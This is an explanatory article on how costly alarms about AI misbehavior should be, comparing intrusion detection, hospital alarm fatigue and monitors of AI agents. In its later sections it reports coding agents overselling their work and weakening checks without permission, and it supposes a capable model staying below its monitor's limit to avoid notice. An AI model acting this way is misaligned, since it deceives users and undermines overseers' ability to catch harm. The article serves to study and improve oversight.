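# How costly should it be to raise an alarm about AI misbehavior?

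## What it costs to raise an alarm, check it and act on it

An alarm about AI misbehavior is any report that an AI system may be doing something harmful and that someone should check. Three kinds of reporter raise alarms. Monitoring software scans an AI system's actions and flags those that look dangerous. Employees of AI companies notice problems at work, such as a failed safety test, and tell a manager, a board or a regulator. Researchers outside the companies test released models for flaws and write to the developer. Each report goes to a receiver, the person or team that must judge whether the alarm is true.

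Companies and governments can make reporting easier by tuning software to flag more, protecting employees who speak up, and paying outside researchers instead of threatening to sue them. Receivers may then get more false alarms than they can handle, meaning alarms that need no response once checked. But if reporting is hard, people may never send true warnings. Hospitals, banks and network-security teams faced this problem long before AI companies did.

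An alarm has three costs, which often fall on different people, so there is no single answer to how costly it should be. The reporter bears the cost of raising it, in effort, money, career risk or legal risk. The receiver bears the cost of checking whether it is true and the cost of acting on it, such as lost work, a delayed product or a customer wrongly cut off.

An alarm can take little effort to raise, check and act on. Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by itself, writes software and runs commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a second model that judges the agent's riskier commands and blocks the ones that look dangerous. This second model raises an alarm with a quick yes-or-no judgment, then checks it in a slower pass by reasoning about the command. Acting on a false alarm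 leads to "a single retry", since the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way.

An engineer who warns that a finished model is unsafe to release may lose a promotion or a job. Checking the warning may occupy a team for weeks, and acting on it may delay a product that the company has already announced. An outside researcher who reports the same flaw risks no promotion, but works unpaid and may worry about a lawsuit. A confidential hotline or a legal protection lowers only the cost of raising an alarm. Each alarm is still as hard to check and act on, and the receiver has more work overall because more alarms arrive. The company also has considerable control over how it treats the engineer, so it can avoid the work of checking and the delay from acting by making it risky to speak up.

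### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A reporter can err by staying silent about real harm or by raising an alarm over nothing. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of software that looks for misbehavior by language models, measures the two errors separately. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor passes as harmless, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Someone who receives an alarm can't work out from these rates alone how likely it is to be true. That likelihood is the precision, the share of alarms that are true, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of watched events that are harmful.

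Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works out the consequences for software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

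Axelsson then imagines a small computer site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records at the same false-alarm rate, 58% are true. But if it catches all 20 and wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, only about 2% are true. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a detector much more than the ability to recognize an attack.

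The general formula is short. With b for the base rate, d for the share of harmful events that the monitor catches and f for the false alarm rate,

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When harm is rare, half of a monitor's alarms are true only if its false-alarm rate is about as low as the rate of harm multiplied by the share of harmful events it detects. If one event in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor must flag fewer than one in 10,000 harmless events for most of its alarms to be true.

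The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The company's monitor raises an alarm when an action is suspicious enough, and the company can set that threshold at either of two levels.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 40 |
| Share of harmless actions flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
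| False alarms | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | about 37% |

The strict setting gives reviewers about 9,900 fewer false alarms but lets 30 more harmful actions through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) does a similar calculation, in which a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. It advises engineers to convert every error rate into an expected number of cases for human reviewers before choosing a threshold.

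Published test scores can hide the problem, because researchers fill test sets with misbehavior. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Half of the transcripts in one main part of the collection are harmful, as are about two thirds in another. On a half-harmful set, the loose monitor in the table would reach a precision of 99%, compared with 0.9% in use. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid scores that shift with the base rate, and report how much harm a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of the harmless transcripts. That limit works for comparing monitors, but as an operating rule it would allow nearly 100,000 false alarms per million harmless transcripts.

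Claude Code's monitor shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers in a working product. Anthropic tuned the quick first pass to err on the side of blocking. That pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real commands from the company's staff and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. Adding the slower second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The dangerous set held only 52 commands, so the 17% represents about nine of them and could easily be some way off, though the direction of the trade-off is clear enough.

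The best field measurement comes from network security. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million alerts raised over four years at an American supercomputing center. The center's nine-member security team had a monitoring tool that produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 the center handled some of them automatically. About 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. At least 27% related to failed attempts, and 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the software correctly matched its rule but the activity was innocent. Benign triggers take up an analyst's time like any other false alarm.

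Despite that volume, four of the 11 successful attacks in the period left no trace in the network alerts that anyone could have used to detect them. The data show that a team can have far too many alarms and still miss over a third of the real attacks, though the proportions will differ elsewhere because the data come from one center and leave out alerts from other tools.

Better rules can ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed harm. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at security centers, found that three kinds of rules significantly increase analysts' workload: rules that match a general feature of an attack, which people believe widens coverage; rules that fire repeatedly without limit; and rules that don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. One center applied the study's design principles and cut its workload without losing coverage. A monitor's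 designers should look for improvements like this first, because they don't cause the monitor to miss more harm. After that, the designers have to choose between more false alarms and more missed harm.

### When an alarm is worth checking

The choice can be put as a rule. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, c the cost of checking it, L the loss that a successful check prevents, and r the chance that the reviewer recognizes the harm when it is there. The receiver pays c for every alarm checked, true or false. The check pays off only if the alarm is true and the reviewer sees that it is, so its expected benefit is p × r × L. Escalation, which means passing the alarm to someone with more time or authority to judge it, is worthwhile when that benefit exceeds the cost:

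p > c / (r × L)

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived the same rule for medicine, giving the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should test or treat a patient. In a later version, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set the threshold for treatment at the harm the treatment does, divided by the product of its effectiveness and the harm of the untreated disease. The harm of treatment corresponds to c, since healthy and sick patients both suffer it. They also multiply that harm by a weight for how much the decision-maker minds it relative to the harm of the disease. The weight matters for alarms because the receiver bears c, while the loss L often falls on other people. A company that counts a dollar of its own costs as heavily as three dollars of other people's losses will set its threshold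 three times too high.

Pauker and Kassirer had two thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor neither tests nor treats, between the two the doctor tests first, and above the upper one the doctor treats without testing. Alarms divide in the same way, and the width of the middle range depends on the cost of acting. If acting costs less than checking, there is no middle range, and a receiver who takes the alarm seriously at all should act without checking. Software can therefore block a suspicious command at once if the only penalty is a retry, but nobody cancels a product launch on an unchecked tip. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) considers a security team whose responses are expensive. Responding to every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The article proposes analyzing how long the team should wait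 before responding.

To apply the rule to the agents above, suppose a check costs $20, a harmful action that nobody stops costs $5,000, and a reviewer recognizes harm 80% of the time. The threshold is then 20 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 0.5%. The loose setting has a precision of 0.9%, so it seems to pass.

The loose setting passes only on average. If both settings use the same suspicion score, the loose one raises all the strict one's alarms and about 9,929 more. Only 30 of the extra alarms, or 0.3%, are true, which is below the threshold. The company would spend about $199,000 checking them to prevent $120,000 of losses. If each harmful action caused a loss of $20,000, the threshold would drop to 0.125% and the extra alarms would be well worth checking. So a monitor with low precision is not necessarily set too loosely, because grave enough harm can justify checking hundreds of false alarms to find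 one true one.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitors that read the internal workings of AI agents, describes both this weighing of benefits and costs and a second approach, which is to cap false alarms and catch as much harm as possible under that cap. The cap suits a receiver with a fixed review budget, meaning a team that can properly check only a limited number of alarms a day. Once the budget is full, checking one alarm means leaving another unchecked. The true value of c is then higher than the reviewer's wages, because it includes the harm that may be missed in the unchecked alarm.

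The rule treats r as a constant, but r may well fall as the number of alarms grows. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on, so he used studies of people who run power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Nurses show a similar decline, known as alarm fatigue. They respond more slowly or weakly after many alarms that needed no response.

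Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers to supervise an AI coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in the session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which probably made them more careless than working programmers would be, and Anthropic published the result in support of a product that replaces human approval. But low stakes don't easily explain the drop of more than two thirds, because the stakes stayed the same throughout the session.

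If the extra alarms from the loose setting tire the reviewers and r falls from 80% to 40% in the example, the threshold doubles to 1% and the loose setting fails to meet it even on average. It also stops less harm. Tired reviewers who recognize 40% of 90 flagged actions stop 36, while fresh reviewers who recognize 80% of 60 stop 48. The loose setting protects better only if its reviewers stay more than two thirds as alert as the strict one's, which is a demanding condition given the drop among Anthropic's testers.

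Receivers also find ways to avoid checking alarms. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point switched off its permission requests or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which act directly on the computer. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, list similar habits among security analysts, such as suppressing whole categories of alert or skimming by the tool's severity score. The researchers suggest that a team track not only its false alarm rate but also the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Both additional measures help a team estimate r, which few receivers can know by intuition.

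### When a price on reporting works as a filter

Software has no career to lose, so its designers have to choose how confident it must be before it raises an alarm. People set this threshold themselves, and they set it higher when they have more to lose by speaking up. Suppose someone believes with probability p that a harm is real, values stopping it at v, and expects to lose k by reporting it. That person reports when p × v exceeds k, that is, when p is greater than k / v. The expected loss therefore deters people who have only a hunch, but not people who are convinced. Economists call such a report a costly signal, and it is believable because the sender would not have accepted the loss without being fairly confident.

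When reporting costs nothing, the reporter has no reason to consider the receiver's cost of checking and may report every faint suspicion. A penalty for silence gives people a reason to report even events they believe are harmless. Some reporting cost is therefore useful, and the threshold rule suggests setting it so that the reporter's threshold, k / v, equals the receiver's, c / (r × L).

For serious harms, reporting should cost the reporter very little. Suppose investigating an engineer's warning costs $50,000, the harm would cost $50 million, and investigators would recognize it half the time. The warning deserves a check if it has a 0.2% chance of being true. If the engineer would personally give $10,000 to see the harm stopped, reporting should cost the engineer $20, or roughly the trouble of writing down the evidence clearly. A 5% chance of losing a job worth $200,000 would raise the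 expected cost to about $10,000, and the engineer would then report only if certain. Modest risks to reporters can stop them from warning about enormous losses because they bear the whole cost of reporting, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

The filter fails in a worse way when some people stand to lose more than others by reporting. Suppose the engineer ran the safety tests and is 90% sure of the danger, but has a work visa tied to the job. A colleague who heard about the tests over lunch is only 15% sure, but has savings and another job offer, and expects to lose only $1,000 by speaking. By the same arithmetic, the colleague reports at any confidence above 10%, while the engineer stays silent. The company receives only the weaker warning, and may conclude from it that its staff have no strong evidence.

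Retaliation, meaning punishment of a reporter by an employer, can deter accurate reports more than baseless ones. A manager can answer a baseless complaint with a few documents, but an accurate one threatens the release and the manager's own position, so the motive to punish is stronger. Where managers act on that motive, reporters with better evidence face more retaliation.

A good filter would deter false reports more than true ones. One way to do this is to require a deposit that the receiver returns if the alarm proves true. Losing reputation after a false alarm works similarly. Both depend on the receiver's judgment. If investigators recognize real harm only half the time, a reporter who is 90% sure still has a 55% chance of losing the deposit.

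It is often better to ask the reporter for evidence. Someone who has watched a model misbehave can usually describe the steps that produced the behavior with little effort, while someone who is guessing cannot. The receiver can follow the same steps, so the reporter's effort also makes the report easier to check. This requirement too can burden the wrong people, since an outside researcher may have seen a real fault once and have no access to the logs that would prove it.

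## Bedside alarms in hospitals

A hospital monitor's alarms place no burden on the people who build it or choose its settings. Nurses have to check each alarm, and patients suffer if the nurses come late. Hospitals have worked this way for decades, and researchers have measured the results.

A bedside monitor takes readings from electrodes on the chest, a clip on the finger and sometimes a tube in an artery. Its software compares heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen with preset limits, and sounds a tone when a reading stays outside them for a few seconds. A separate program searches the heart's electrical signal for dangerous rhythms. Unless someone changes the settings, every patient in a unit has the same limits. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) examined the intensive care units of the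 University of California, San Francisco. The standard settings there triggered an alarm when the heart rate fell below 50 or rose above 130 beats a minute, or when blood oxygen fell below 90%.

### Who pays for limits that miss almost nothing

A patient whose heart stops needs help within minutes, so hospitals choose limits that should catch every such emergency. A single limit for a whole unit also has to suit its most fragile patients. Fear of blame probably influences the choice too, since a missed cardiac arrest can lead to an inquiry and nobody investigates a needless alarm. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) report in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* that Israeli hospitals are allowed to let nurses set alarm limits, but most have reserved the decision for physicians. They attribute this to the lack of a national policy, hospitals' concern about risk and physicians'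 reluctance to hand over clinical responsibilities. A nurse who hears an alarm all night may therefore have no authority to adjust it.

Some alarms stay in use after the reason for them has gone. In the 1960s doctors believed that extra beats from the heart's lower chambers led to lethal rhythms, and they treated the extra beats with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found that the drugs led to more deaths than a placebo did. Monitors still flag the extra beats. In San Francisco the beats set off 854,901 alarms in one month, a third of the total, although the hospital had reduced these alarms to silent messages on a screen.

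That total was 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients in March 2013. Of these, 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two such patients would hear an alarm from one of them about every four minutes. Spending one minute checking each alarm would take about three hours of a 12-hour shift.

Four nurses with doctorates then compared 12,671 heart rhythm alarms of six kinds with the patients' other readings and medical records. In 88.8% of cases, the patient did not have the rhythm that the monitor had indicated.

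| Alarm | Number examined | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that can be lethal) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (needs no treatment) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

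A single patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, but the error rate was high among the other patients too. Even if all of that patient's alarms were wrong, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also wrong.

Many of the correct alarms also needed no response. After Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia remained. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. Hospital researchers call correct alarms that need no response "nonactionable". These alarms resemble the benign triggers in network security.

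Emergencies are rare, so the base-rate problem makes some false alarms inevitable, but poor design adds more. The monitors did not fully use all seven available electrical signals. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one signal plainly showed heartbeats. Software that used that signal could have prevented those alarms without missing more emergencies.

### Whether needless alarms slow nurses down

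In 2010 a patient at a prominent American hospital died after a cardiac arrest. The monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues recount that federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also warned that patients have died after staff silenced alarms. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, the FDA and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue.

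Investigators in such cases work backward from a death. They can establish that staff missed an alarm, but not how often staff ignore alarms without harm, or whether a quieter unit would have saved the patient.

Christopher Bonafide, a pediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and colleagues tried to measure the effect by filming nurses at work. In a pilot covering 210 hours of care and 5,070 alarms, nurses responded more slowly when they had faced more needless alarms in the previous two hours. The larger study that followed covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that recent exposure to needless alarms made no difference to response times in that study.

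The median response took 10.4 minutes, but nurses reached a child with an alarm for a lethal rhythm in 1.2 minutes. They took 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed action, and 10.7 minutes if not. They came sooner when no family member was in the room, and nurses in their first year responded about twice as fast as the others. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses intuitively judge how likely an alarm is to mean that a life is in danger.

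That explanation differs from fatigue. Worn-out nurses would respond more slowly to everything, including the most important alarms, while nurses who have learned that a certain alarm is usually wrong would be slow to answer only that one. If fatigue is the problem, removing any alarms should help. If nurses are discounting unreliable alarms, the hospital has to make those alarms more accurate, and removing others will do little. The Philadelphia results fit discounting better, though response times also depended on how long the nurse had been working, which suggests that tiredness played some part.

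Evidence from Sweden suggests the same. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms in 11 seconds and milder ones in 132 seconds. For every additional 100 alarms an hour, the typical delay grew by less than a second for the most severe alarms and by about 21 seconds for milder ones. However, staff could confirm an alarm at the monitor without assessing the patient, and the researchers could not tell true alarms from false ones. The departments also tended to have more staff on duty when alarms were frequent, which could hide a slowdown.

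None of these studies can establish causation, because none randomly assigned nurses to noisy or quiet conditions. A restless child sets off many false alarms, and a nurse who knows the child may have good reason to wait. Busy hours bring more alarms and more of the other work that delays nurses. Also, only 50 alarms needed action, which is too few to show much about how nurses respond when a child is in danger.

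Every alarm is worth checking, even though so few are true. If a check takes a minute and costs a dollar in wages, and one alarm in 235 needs action, as in Philadelphia, finding each child who needs help costs $235. The hospital's difficulty is that nurses have limited time for checks, and it doesn't get more nurses when there are more alarms.

### Short delays, limits for each patient and conditional alarms

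The simplest remedy is to wait before sounding the alarm, because a finger clip often misreads when the hand moves and the reading recovers by itself. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016) tested different settings on the stored oxygen readings of 962 patients. Lowering the alarm limit from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds removed 62% of the alarms. The share of alarms for dips that ended within a minute fell from 71% to 27%. Because the researchers used old records, they could not learn whether a later warning would have hurt anyone.

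The safe delay depends on how fast the harm develops. All 12 of the San Francisco episodes of ventricular tachycardia that lasted at least 30 seconds were life-threatening. Five of the six patients who had them died, including three who had asked not to be resuscitated. Drew and colleagues therefore considered a 30-second delay too extreme. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the correct alarms for this rhythm and kept those for all 12 life-threatening episodes. A one-minute delay is reasonable for alarms that detect signs that the heart muscle is short of blood, because doctors count those signs only if they last a minute, and 91% of these alarms were shorter.

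A second remedy is to fit the alarm limits to each patient. One San Francisco patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, at or just above the limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Such patients are few, but in the simulation by Lansdowne and colleagues, a tenth of the patients accounted for 57% of the overall alarm rate at the stricter setting. A study cited in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* found 43% fewer needless alarms after staff adjusted heart and breathing limits by 15%.

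But most patients with many alarms have them only for part of their stay, so nurses, whom the alarms already interrupt, have to keep revisiting the limits. On some children's wards, staff reviewed individual patients' alarms at safety meetings. The children they discussed then had fewer alarms, but staff discussed fewer than one patient per ward per day, so the total number of alarms on the wards did not change.

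Software can prompt nurses to adjust alarm limits. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, evaluated a program in a 56-bed intensive care unit. When a nurse had silenced the same alarm five times in half an hour, or the patient had been outside a limit for more than a fifth of that time, a window appeared on the monitor with an option to change the limit. The researchers compared two months before the program was introduced with two months after. The alarms the program covered fell by 4.7%, from about 92 to 87 per bed per day. Heart-rate, breathing and blood-pressure alarms fell by 9% to 16%, but oxygen alarms hardly changed.

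The year before, the unit had already lowered its oxygen limit to 88% and lengthened the delay, which may explain why the program had so little effect there. The program also left the decision to the nurse, who could close the window. At least one of the researchers worked for the program's manufacturer, though a reduction of only 4.7% doesn't suggest that they exaggerated its effect.

Conditional alarms sound only when a further condition holds, such as a second sensor showing the same problem. Suppose each of two sensors detects 95% of emergencies and gives a false signal in 5% of harmless moments. If their errors are unrelated, requiring both to agree cuts false signals to 0.25% but raises missed emergencies from 5% to nearly 10%. False alarms fall much less when the same thing disturbs both sensors, so a second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. In one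 San Francisco recording, a patient's movement, probably toothbrushing, mimicked a lethal heart rhythm and also drove the breathing reading to 162 breaths a minute. The blood-pressure reading was unaffected, which revealed the error.

Philips (2026), which makes monitors, describes a 36-bed project at a children's hospital that combined conditional oxygen alarms with tiered delays. Under tiered delays, a slight drop in oxygen must last longer than a deep one before the alarm sounds. The project also tracked emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests, which matter more to patients than the number of alarms.

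### Whether patients fared any better

A cardiology unit for children achieved a much larger reduction by changing several things together. Between 2014 and 2017, its staff introduced new notification equipment, new rules for when an alarm should reach a nurse, and new bedside routines, and turned off the sound on every bedside monitor. Initial notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. The share of nurses who said they could respond appropriately and quickly rose from 32% to 76%. Transfers to intensive care and the severity of patients' illness did not change.

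Nurses in that unit clearly had a better working day, but it's less certain how much patients benefited. The unit made so many changes at once that nobody can tell which ones mattered or what would have happened without them. Notifications can also fall because fewer alarms reach nurses, even if patients cross the limits as often as before. The unchanged rate of transfers is somewhat reassuring, but it would not show whether nurses reached a few patients too late.

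Recent hospital projects have similar weaknesses. Cleveland Clinic's *Raising the Alarm on Rising CMU Notifications* (2025) reports that notifications on one unit fell from 1,039 to 820 a month after staff training, but it gives no patient outcomes. The staff started the project because notifications were rising, and an unusually high number often drops on its own. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (2025) does report fewer adverse outcomes in a Chinese recovery room. However, the project team recorded these outcomes itself, using a checklist of events tied to alarm handling, and compared only the periods before and after the change.

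A stronger trial tested the opposite change, adding monitoring where there had been little. Two surgical wards alternated between continuous monitoring and occasional checks, with each ward's starting method chosen at random. ReachMD reports that continuous monitoring appeared to reduce the time patients spent with low oxygen, but short-term clinical results were broadly similar. Staff did not adequately record how nurses responded, and the trial could not assess alarm fatigue.

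Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence that alarm management improves patient safety. They also found no proof that combining several measures works better than using one.

The studies are far too small to detect rare deaths. Ruppel and colleagues found no alarm-related harm among 659 patients after the change, but the true rate could still be as high as about one patient in 220, since the upper limit is about 3/n when no events occur among n patients. If a change in alarm settings doubled the rate of alarm-related deaths from one to two in 10,000 patients, researchers would need about 235,000 patients before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The unit that Ruppel and colleagues studied would take about 60 years to treat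 235,000 patients. Hospitals can remove many alarms without causing harm common enough to show up in a small study, but nobody has shown that the changes save lives or that they never cause a death.

### What carries over to software monitors

The easiest lesson to apply to AI systems is to look for the few sources that produce most of the alarms. If a company's monitor keeps flagging one harmless program, the company can fix the rule that causes those alarms.

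Delaying an AI alarm to see whether the signal persists would be pointless, because a harmful command can delete data before any useful delay ends. Software can instead hold the command while a second check runs, an option doctors don't have because they cannot pause a patient's heart.

Separate limits for each AI agent could prevent many false alarms, since an agent that tests security will look suspicious by ordinary standards. But a capable AI system might learn to avoid notice by staying below its limit, which patients do not do with their heart rates. Raising an agent's limit because it has set off many alarms could also give more freedom to the agent that most needs watching. Conditional alarms have the same weakness as in hospitals, because two monitors built on the same language model may misjudge the same action, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

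AI companies can measure how well reviewers perform by planting a harmful action among real ones and seeing who notices, as Anthropic did with its testers. This is an advantage over hospitals, which can't put a patient in danger to test the nurses.

The biggest difference between bedside alarms and alarms about AI is how long it takes to find out whether an alarm was true. A nurse can usually tell by looking at the patient. Even the San Francisco reviewers, who worked afterward from recordings, left only 15 of 12,671 alarms undecided. A suspicion that a model is hiding its abilities may take weeks to investigate, and the investigators may still disagree. Without clear answers, a company cannot calculate its monitor's precision or tell whether a new threshold is safer than the old one.

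Slow answers also make unresolved alarms pile up. The average number of open alarms equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days needed to settle each one. If 20 alarms arrive a day and each takes ten minutes to settle, usually none are open. If each takes two weeks, an average of 280 are open, and for each the company must decide whether to keep the system running before it knows the answer.

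## Monitors that send AI agents' actions to human reviewers

AI agents edit files, run commands and send messages far faster than anyone can review. Companies therefore put a monitor between the agents and the people who oversee them. The monitor may be a set of fixed rules, a language model or both. It scores how suspicious each action is, sends actions that score above a threshold to a reviewer, and lets the rest go ahead.

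Some monitors hold an action until a reviewer decides whether to allow it. A correct alarm then prevents the harm, but a false one leaves the agent idle until the reviewer responds. Other monitors let the action run and send the reviewer a record afterward. The agent doesn't wait, but a correct alarm can only stop the harm from spreading or happening again.

Raising an alarm costs almost nothing, as with bedside monitors. The company pays reviewers to check the alarms, and if they miss something, the people whose data or money the agents can reach suffer. Often the reviewer is the user who gave the agent its task. These users check alarms in their own working time, and each time they refuse an action, they delay a job they want finished.

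### How a review budget fixes the threshold

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, and five reviewers each spend six hours a day on checks that take three minutes. Together, the reviewers can check 600 actions a day. The company should send them the 600 most suspicious ones, so the threshold is the score of the 600th. Checking several thousand might be worth the cost, but the reviewers don't have time.

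If reviewers check the k most suspicious actions, H(k) of which are harmful, and recognize each harmful action with probability r, they stop r × H(k) harmful actions on average. Suppose 100 of the day's actions are harmful and 50 of those are among the 600 most suspicious. The next 600 might contain only ten more, because those actions are less suspicious.

| | Actions checked | Harmful ones among them | Chance of recognizing harm | Harmful actions stopped |
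|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangement | 600 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Lower threshold, half the time per check | 1,200 | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| Lower threshold, twice as many reviewers | 1,200 | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| Better ranking | 600 | 75 | 80% | 60 |

In this example, the company would stop more harmful actions with a better ranking and its original five reviewers than with twice as many reviewers and the current ranking. If it lowered the threshold without hiring anyone, it would do worse than before, because reviewers would have to rush and would miss more harmful actions.

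Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a ranking's usefulness because it counts thousands of correctly sorted harmless actions that nobody would have checked anyway. For security alerts, Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging a ranking by its top k alerts, with k set to the number analysts can handle in a day.

With a budget, the right threshold also changes from day to day. If the agents take twice as many actions tomorrow, about 1,200 will exceed today's threshold, and the company must raise it, let a queue build up or hurry the reviewers. If the agents' work grows tenfold and the team stays the same size, the share of actions the team checks falls from 0.06% to 0.006%. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its developers, also assume that people can audit only a small share of what the model does.

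Reviewers who see only the top 600 actions cannot tell how much harm lies below the threshold. In the example, 50 of the other 999,400 actions are harmful, so the team would need about 20,000 random checks to find one, which would take up all of its reviews for a month. Planting harmful actions, as Anthropic did with its testers, takes much less effort and also gives an estimate of what the monitor misses, though the planted actions may not resemble the real ones.

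### How often coding agents misbehave

The number of true alarms depends on how often agents do something wrong. In 2026, researchers examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and some from their own work. In 1.8% of the public sessions, they found severe overselling, in which an agent tells the user that its work is more complete or better tested than it is. In 1.9%, they found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. They counted a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going into a live product.

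A language model judged the sessions, a second model argued against each severe finding, and the researchers read some of the cases. The base-rate problem applies here too. If the judging model wrongly found severe evasion in 1% of honest sessions, about half of the reported cases would be mistakes. The researchers revised their instructions to avoid such errors, but the true rate could still be noticeably lower than the reported rate. It could also be higher, since the model may have missed some cases.

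A rate of 2% per session is 200 times the rate of one in 10,000 actions in the earlier examples, partly because a session contains many actions. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of about 65% on whole sessions, compared with 0.9% on single actions. A company can get far more reliable alarms by scoring sessions, but the reviewer then has much more to read, and the harm may be done before the session ends.

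At this rate, even a perfect monitor could flag more sessions than reviewers have time to check. A company whose agents ran 10,000 sessions a day would have about 190 with severe monitor evasion. At half an hour each, checking them would take 95 hours, but the five reviewers in the example have only 30. The monitor would have to rank sessions by how much harm they could do as well as by how likely they are to be harmful, since few would be as serious as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents.

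### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled a reviewer who becomes less careful as the alarms mount up. Turan assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them hard to judge, and labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a small language model, Claude Haiku, gave the others a risk score from 0 to 100. Each decision by the monitor then had a cost:

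| Turan's label | Action runs unchecked | Action goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 (false alarm) |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 (catastrophe) | 1 |

The cost table nearly guarantees the result that the lowest-cost policy was to send almost everything to the reviewer. Sending all 125 actions costs 73, or 1 for each of the 42 safe actions and 1 for each of the 31 that should be blocked. A policy that lets even one of those 31 through costs at least 80, however well it handles everything else. The monitor could lower the total only by letting safe actions through without a single serious mistake, and on this set Haiku had to flag nearly every safe action to miss nothing dangerous. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet, could safely let through only a small share. Turan acknowledges that a ratio less extreme than 50 to 1 would move the lowest-cost policy away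 from escalating everything.

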